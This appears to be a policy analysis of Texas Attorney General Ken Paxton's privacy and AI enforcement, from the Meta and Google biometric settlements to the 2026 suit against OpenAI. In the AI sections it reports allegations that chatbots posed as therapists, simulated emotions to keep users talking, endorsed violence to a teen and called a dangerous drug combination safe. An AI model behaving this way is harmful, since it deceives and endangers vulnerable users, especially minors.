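**Meta.** The first CUBI case concerned Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature from 2011 that helped users name the people in their photos. According to the Texas Attorney General, Facebook turned it on automatically and for more than a decade ran facial recognition software on virtually every face in the photos people uploaded. The office began work on the case in 2020 and sued Meta in February 2022 under CUBI and the DTPA. By then Facebook had settled a similar case brought under an Illinois law.

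Meta called the suit meritless and fought it for more than two years. After mediation, it agreed on July 30, 2024, to pay $1.4 billion over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay Record $1.4 Billion to End Texas Biometric Suit* (2024) reported that a Harrison County judge signed the agreement. Paxton's office called it the largest settlement any single state had ever won. Meta might have faced a much larger penalty at trial. At $25,000 each, 56,000 violations would total $1.4 billion, and the state alleged that Meta had captured the faces of millions of Texans.

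Paxton sued Google twice in 2022. The January suit accused it of misleading people about location tracking, and the state later added claims about searches in its browser's private "Incognito" mode. The October suit, under CUBI and the DTPA, was about face geometry and voiceprints.

These cases were going badly for Texas. In January 2025, a state appeals court ruled that Google did not have enough ties to Texas for the location case to proceed there. Days later, another appeals court allowed Google to question the state under oath about its allegations. Texas had appealed both rulings when Google agreed on May 9 to pay $1.375 billion. Norton Rose Fulbright, which represented Texas, described this as an agreement in principle that later became final. Paxton announced a settlement in October 2025, which is probably why some accounts date the settlement to that month.

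The settlement required little change from Google. The company had to update its privacy disclosures, which it said it had already done or announced. Its spokesman said in Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) that the claims were old and concerned "product policies we have long since changed".

Texas got far more money by suing alone. Forty other states had settled location claims with Google in 2022 for a total of $391.5 million, and Nebraska, one of the two states leading the case, received $11.9 million. But their agreement limited how Google could share location data with advertisers and required yearly compliance reports. Money from the Texas settlements goes to the state treasury, not to the people whose data the companies collected.

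Paxton's second settlement with Meta, in August 2026, was about child safety. Klibanoff (2026) reported that Meta would pay more than $1 billion and also limit teenagers to two hours a day, tighten its age checks and turn off notifications during school hours.

The office has also sued over driving data. In August 2024 it accused General Motors of selling records of customers' trips, speed and seatbelt use to companies that turned them into scores for insurers. The TDPSA had taken effect only six weeks earlier, so the office relied on the DTPA. In January 2025 it used the TDPSA for the first time, suing the insurer Allstate for allegedly collecting data on drivers' movements through software hidden in other companies' phone apps. Both companies contested the claims.

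### Private lawyers and their fees

Private firms did much of the work in the Meta and Google cases. Until 2020 Paxton rarely hired outside lawyers, and those he did hire worked for free or by the hour. Then the aides who had reported him to the FBI left. One of them, Darren McCarty, was supposed to lead a planned antitrust case against Google, but he resigned in October 2020. Less than two months later Paxton hired two outside firms, Keller Postman and The Lanier Law Firm, for that case. By July 2025 his office had approved 13 contingent-fee contracts in ten years, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Under these contracts, a firm earns money only if the state wins or settles. California and New York approved none over the same period, and Pennsylvania approved one.

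The contracts pay the firm either a percentage of the recovery or four times its normal hourly charges, whichever is lower. The multiplier compensates the firm for the risk of earning nothing. It raised the rate for a senior lawyer who normally charged $945 an hour to $3,780. In the Meta case, 11 percent of the settlement would have been $154 million, but the hourly formula came to less, so Keller Postman billed $97 million, including expenses.

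| Case | Settlement | Outside firms | Amount billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, facial recognition | $1.4 billion | Keller Postman and McKool Smith | $143 million |
| Google, location, search and biometric data | $1.375 billion | Norton Rose Fulbright | $156.5 million |

Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) gives a lower total for Meta, apparently because it leaves out expenses. The Google figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026) and is less than half the $350 million that ProPublica had thought possible. Together the bills equal almost 11 percent of the two settlements.

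Paxton told state senators that technology companies have "practically unlimited resources" and would overwhelm most legal teams. His office said that Texas "could not have gotten a better return on its investment". The firms also took a risk, since Google's victories on appeal show that Norton Rose Fulbright could have worked for three years and earned nothing. The cap on fees is itself a reform. Lucy Nashed of Texans for Lawsuit Reform, which campaigned for the rules, told the Southeast Texas Record that they prevent "outrageous fees" like those in the state's 1998 tobacco settlement. Private lawyers earned $3.2 billion from that case, and the attorney general who hired them, Dan Morales, later went to prison for related corruption.

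Critics doubt that Texas needed outside counsel. Chris Toth, a former head of the National Association of Attorneys General, said that large states should have the lawyers to handle such cases themselves. The Texas attorney general's office has more than 700 lawyers, and its antitrust and consumer protection divisions kept a combined staff of more than 80 after the whistleblowers left. Cornyn, who said he never hired outside counsel as attorney general, blamed the scandal for driving good lawyers away.

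Paxton's choice of firms is harder to defend. Texas does not require competitive bids, and his office sought none for these contracts. Zina Bash, Keller Postman's co-lead counsel on the Meta case, had been a senior adviser to Paxton. Norton Rose Fulbright's lead lawyer on the Google cases gave his campaign $5,000 three times, twice within 16 days of signing a contract with the state. Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his impeachment trial, won a share of an antitrust case against three investment firms. None of this proves favoritism, and Buzbee said he believed other firms had also interviewed for that case. But without bids, nobody can tell whether Texas could have paid less. In New Mexico, outside lawyers could collect up to $1.27 billion from a $25 billion court win against Meta (Scarcella, 2026, *New Mexico's outside lawyers could collect up to $1.27 billion*). That is a far larger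 sum but only about 5 percent of the recovery. Florida caps such fees at $50 million.

McCarty objected instead that private lawyers have less reason to insist on changes in a company's behavior because they earn a share of the money. The first Google deal is consistent with his argument, but Paxton's office accepted its terms and deserves at least as much blame as the lawyers.

### National leader or neglected office

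The office's account of its first year called Texas "the national leader" in protecting people's data. The two settlements are good evidence for this, as is the opinion of Joanna Forster, a lawyer for large technology companies, who told The Texas Tribune that Paxton had "been winning". The office also said in support that its Allstate lawsuit was the first in the country under a comprehensive state privacy law, but that claim needs qualifying because Duball had reported in 2024 that California was already enforcing its own.

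Nathan Johnson, who takes over as attorney general in January, said Paxton had neglected parts of the office, including consumer protection and antitrust, in favor of partisan lawsuits (The Gilmer Mirror, *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure*, 2026). Since the election, Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen contentious cases against nonprofits and individuals. Johnson called the cases "political stunts".

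Both men had political reasons for what they said. Johnson had just won an election by promising to clean up the office. Paxton campaigned on his technology cases and sued Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord in the last days of his runoff against Cornyn. "Neglected" is the wrong word for the technology work. It may be a fairer description of the rest of consumer protection, such as cases against local businesses that cheat their customers, but neither Johnson nor Paxton's office has offered figures on those. Johnson's charge is also more plausible if he means the office's own staff, because Paxton hired private lawyers to run his large antitrust cases against Google and the investment firms.

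## The AI cases, from hospital software to ChatGPT

Paxton's office has announced six actions concerning AI products since September 2024. The first ended in a written agreement, the next four were investigations, and the latest is a lawsuit. None of those four investigations has led to a reported case about an AI product.

| Announced | Company | Concern | Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
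| September 2024 | Pieces Technologies | Advertised accuracy of hospital software | DTPA | Five-year agreement, running to September 2029 |
| December 2024 | Character.AI and 14 others | Minors' privacy and safety | SCOPE Act, TDPSA | Suit against Discord in May 2026; none reported against Character.AI |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek | Handling of Texans' data | TDPSA | No reported suit or settlement |
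| August 2025 | Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | Chatbots presented as mental health help | DTPA | No reported suit or settlement over this |
| May 2026 | Meta | AI-powered glasses | No claim filed | No reported suit or settlement over this |
| October 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | ChatGPT's safety and its use by minors | DTPA, SCOPE Act | Apparently pending |

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Such software can "hallucinate", or produce statements its source material does not support. For example, a summary could list a drug the patient never took.

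Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Paxton's office concluded that this figure and others like it were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, which would violate the DTPA.

A rate that low is hard for a hospital to check. The rate depends on which errors count as severe and on whether the 100,000 refers to whole summaries or to single statements within them. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

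In September 2024 Pieces signed a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance that required no payment. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about. Paxton said companies that sell AI for high-stakes settings owe it to the public to be open about its risks and limits.

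Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products. The complaint has some merit, because the office had presented the deal as a response to a safety risk, but no court ever decided whether the advertised rate was wrong. Still, the terms were modest and sensible, and they require Pieces to disclose information that a hospital choosing software would want.

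### Four investigations

In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The families alleged, among other things, that one of the chatbots had told a 17-year-old it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time. Days later Paxton announced an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, over how they protect minors. Character.AI said it took safety seriously and was adding protections for teenagers.

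Paxton also acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became hugely popular in the United States in January 2025. He banned the chatbot from his office's devices. In February he told the company that it was violating the TDPSA and demanded information about its app from Apple and Google. He described DeepSeek as a proxy for the Chinese Communist Party that threatened Americans' data and the country's lead in AI. DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly.

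In August 2025, Paxton sent civil investigative demands to Character.AI and to Meta, whose AI Studio lets people build their own chatbots. He said some chatbots posed as sources of emotional support and could convince children they were getting real mental health care. He also objected that chatbots promised confidentiality while the terms of service let the companies record conversations and use them for advertising and product development. Both companies pointed to their disclaimers. Meta said it labels its chatbots as AI and designs them to refer people to professionals when appropriate. Character.AI said it adds extra warnings when a user names a character "therapist" or "doctor".

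Those disclaimers could help the companies under the DTPA, but a general notice may not undo the impression left by a chatbot that tells a distressed teenager it is a licensed therapist. No Texas court has yet decided the question.

Paxton's office announced its investigation of Meta's AI glasses in May 2026, within days of suing Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). If glasses identify the people their wearer looks at, they could raise the same legal question as Facebook's photo tagging, which cost Meta $1.4 billion.

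It is hard to tell what these investigations achieved. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters, a bigger change than Texas had obtained from any AI company through an agreement. But families in several states were also suing the company, which agreed to settle some of those lawsuits in January 2026. Paxton's inquiries probably added to the pressure without being its main source.

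### The suit against OpenAI

Paxton sued OpenAI on October 23, 2026, eleven days before the Senate election. He filed in Collin County, his home county, where he had sued Snap under the same two laws in February. He accused Snap of promoting Snapchat as safe for teenagers despite its addictive features, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* (2026). The OpenAI petition is 67 pages long and names six OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

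The petition opens with a remark it attributes to Altman from 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but produce great companies in the meantime. The state's two counts, however, concern what OpenAI told its customers and how it treats children.

**Deception.** The DTPA count accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers and of misrepresenting the product. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes the main allegations. Texas says that ChatGPT "functions unreliably" and promotes self-harm, while OpenAI calls it reliable and safe. Texas also says that ChatGPT simulates human emotions to win users' trust and keep them talking.

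The reliability claim resembles the one against Pieces, but Pieces had published a specific number. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it makes mistakes. The state's safety claim looks stronger, because parents would not learn from a general warning about mistakes that a chatbot might encourage a child to self-harm.

Texas describes several deaths to show the danger. Sam Nelson, a teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in 2025, and Texas alleges that he had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. The perpetrator of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had also had long conversations with the chatbot. Texas relies on private lawsuits and news reports for some of these accounts, and repeating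 them in a state's petition does not make them better established.

However, Texas may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. In a DTPA case brought by the attorney general, the central question is whether the company misled consumers, and the state does not have to show that a particular person relied on a false statement and was harmed as a result. A family suing over a death has a much harder task. The incidents help Texas mainly if they show that OpenAI knew its assurances were untrue.

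Under the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety, Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that the paid version asks for an age but does not check it. It also alleges that OpenAI does not confirm that a person claiming to be a child's parent is one, and does not give parents the controls the law requires, such as a way to limit the sale of a child's data. OpenAI does offer parental controls, but the two sides dispute whether they are good enough.

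This count faces two legal obstacles. A federal court blocked the SCOPE Act's age checks in 2025, so the state's claims about parental tools are probably safer. The legislature also wrote the act for services where users interact with one another and post content for others to see, but most people use ChatGPT alone. A judge may therefore have to decide whether the act covers a chatbot before considering whether OpenAI broke it.

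Texas courts allow DTPA claims against individuals for false statements they make on a company's behalf, which gives the state a basis for suing Altman personally. Radar Digital reported that the state wants to hold him responsible for his own decisions and public statements. But he and OpenAI are based in California and may argue that a Texas court lacks jurisdiction over them. Google won that argument on appeal in its location-tracking case before it settled.

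### What Texas wants the court to order

Texas is seeking up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, plus legal fees and OpenAI's gains from the alleged deception. The petition lists the total as more than $1 million, which is a standard category in Texas court filings, not an estimate. OpenAI could owe far more because the product is so popular.

The orders Paxton has requested would matter more than the money. One would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. Others would require proper age verification and restrict features that encourage compulsive use. The most ambitious would stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards and agreed to the release.

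No Texas law requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, and legislators had already rejected the broader first draft of TRAIGA. Paxton is in effect asking one judge to impose on one company a stricter rule than the legislature would pass for the industry. A court can order a company to stop deceiving people, and it might accept some outside monitoring to make sure the company complies, but giving an evaluator a veto over every future model is much harder to justify as a remedy for false advertising. Paxton may have asked for more than he expected to get, as plaintiffs often do, to have something to trade in a settlement.

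The order would nominally apply only in Texas. But Joanna Forster, a lawyer who represents technology companies, told The Texas Tribune that companies facing different rules in different states can run separate versions, leave a state, or build everything to the strictest standard. She thought none of these options was good for the industry. If OpenAI chose the last one, a Texas evaluator would have influence over what the rest of the country can use.

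Paxton did not use TRAIGA, and there is still no reported case under it. The law would have required him to prove intent and, to sue when he did, to notify OpenAI by late August.

### OpenAI's response and the other states

OpenAI did not immediately comment on the Texas suit, and no later reply or ruling has been reported. Its answers to other states show its position. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026, accusing it and Altman of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly urged the people accused in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to an account carried by WIXY.

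Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. OpenAI told them it had built protections for different age groups but admitted that no safety system is perfect. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Texas either borrowed from Florida's complaint against OpenAI or worked from the same draft. Florida's complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, attributed OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", and Texas used the same words in October. Paxton's press release also repeated Florida's line about mass shooters being "aided and abetted in deadly rampages". States often share legal work, and there is nothing improper about it, but the overlap makes the Texas suit weaker evidence that Paxton's own team had investigated OpenAI in depth. He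 had again hired private lawyers, including Ashley Keller and his impeachment lawyer, Tony Buzbee.

### Paxton's view of AI

In these cases, Paxton has treated AI risk mostly as a consumer problem and has not set out a general theory of it. He accuses companies of selling products that are less safe or accurate than they claim, collecting too much data and making children dependent on the products. DeepSeek is the exception, because he also worried that a foreign rival could overtake American companies. That concern is in tension with his request to delay new models from one of the leading American developers.

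His demands have grown in two years. In 2024 he wanted Pieces to explain its numbers, and the company could keep selling its software as before. In 2026 he argued that the rapid advance of AI gave OpenAI a responsibility to protect its users as well as warn them, and he asked a court to keep children off its main product. His office also blamed ChatGPT for a much broader list of harms, including adults losing their critical thinking skills and professionals suffering "public humiliation", probably a reference to people caught submitting work with invented facts or citations.

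Protecting children is the most consistent theme, and it was also good politics. "In Washington, I will not stop fighting to protect Texas children from Big Tech," Paxton said after winning the May runoff. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told The Texas Tribune that Paxton was responding to a real problem but might not have taken it up if the politics had been bad. That seems about right. Paxton was suing technology companies years before he ran for the Senate, but the campaign gave him a reason to sue faster and more publicly.

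### Elon Musk and Grok

The OpenAI suit also helped one of Paxton's most important backers. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, left, and later sued them both. He now has a competing chatbot, Grok, and gave heavily to outside groups supporting Paxton's Senate campaign. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted the rivalry and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, which users had used to make pornographic "deepfakes" from photographs of real people, including children. California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Paxton has no reported response to the comparison.

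Paxton's suit can be explained without Musk. Nine states had already brought similar cases, eight of them the week before, and Paxton was already suing technology companies for endangering children. He was also in a close Senate race, which gave him a strong incentive to join in. Nothing public shows that Musk asked for the suit or knew about it in advance.

Paxton's silence on Grok is harder to explain. TRAIGA would have been little help, since its deepfake rule requires "sole intent" and Grok does many other things. But Paxton did not need TRAIGA to sue OpenAI, and he could have used the DTPA to ask whether Musk's company had misled Texans about Grok's safety. He could also have just opened an investigation, as he did with 15 companies in a single day in 2024, and sexual images of children are at least as serious as anything he accused those companies of. His office may be investigating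 Grok without having announced it, but it has usually been quick to publicize its technology cases. The most reasonable criticism is therefore that he spared Musk, not that he invented a case against OpenAI.

### What Johnson may do with the cases

Nathan Johnson will inherit the OpenAI suit in January if Paxton does not drop it first. Paxton has already dropped other cases, but the ones The Gilmer Mirror named were against nonprofits and out-of-state doctors, not technology companies. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told Rahman (2026), in *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*, that an attorney general has "enormous discretion" over which cases to pursue or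 abandon.

Johnson's priorities give him reason to keep the technology cases. In a Texas Tribune interview that The Gilmer Mirror republished, he listed consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and market competition among his most urgent concerns. The OpenAI suit is a consumer protection case that at least one Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes of Arizona, has also brought. Johnson would have less reason to defend the suit's timing, its most sweeping demands or the decision to hire Buzbee, because he campaigned against corruption and has promised to look at how Paxton ran the office. He could drop the demand for a court-approved evaluator, replace the outside lawyers and still pursue the rest of the case.

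In August 2026 Johnson also proposed an "AI audit" of the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws to find where they fail to cover harms from AI, according to Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). He would then ask the legislature to update them, which Paxton did not make a priority. New laws could eventually mean the office no longer has to apply a 1973 law, or one written for social media, to chatbots. The legislature's next regular session begins on January 12, less than two weeks after Johnson would take office, and the one after that is in 2029.
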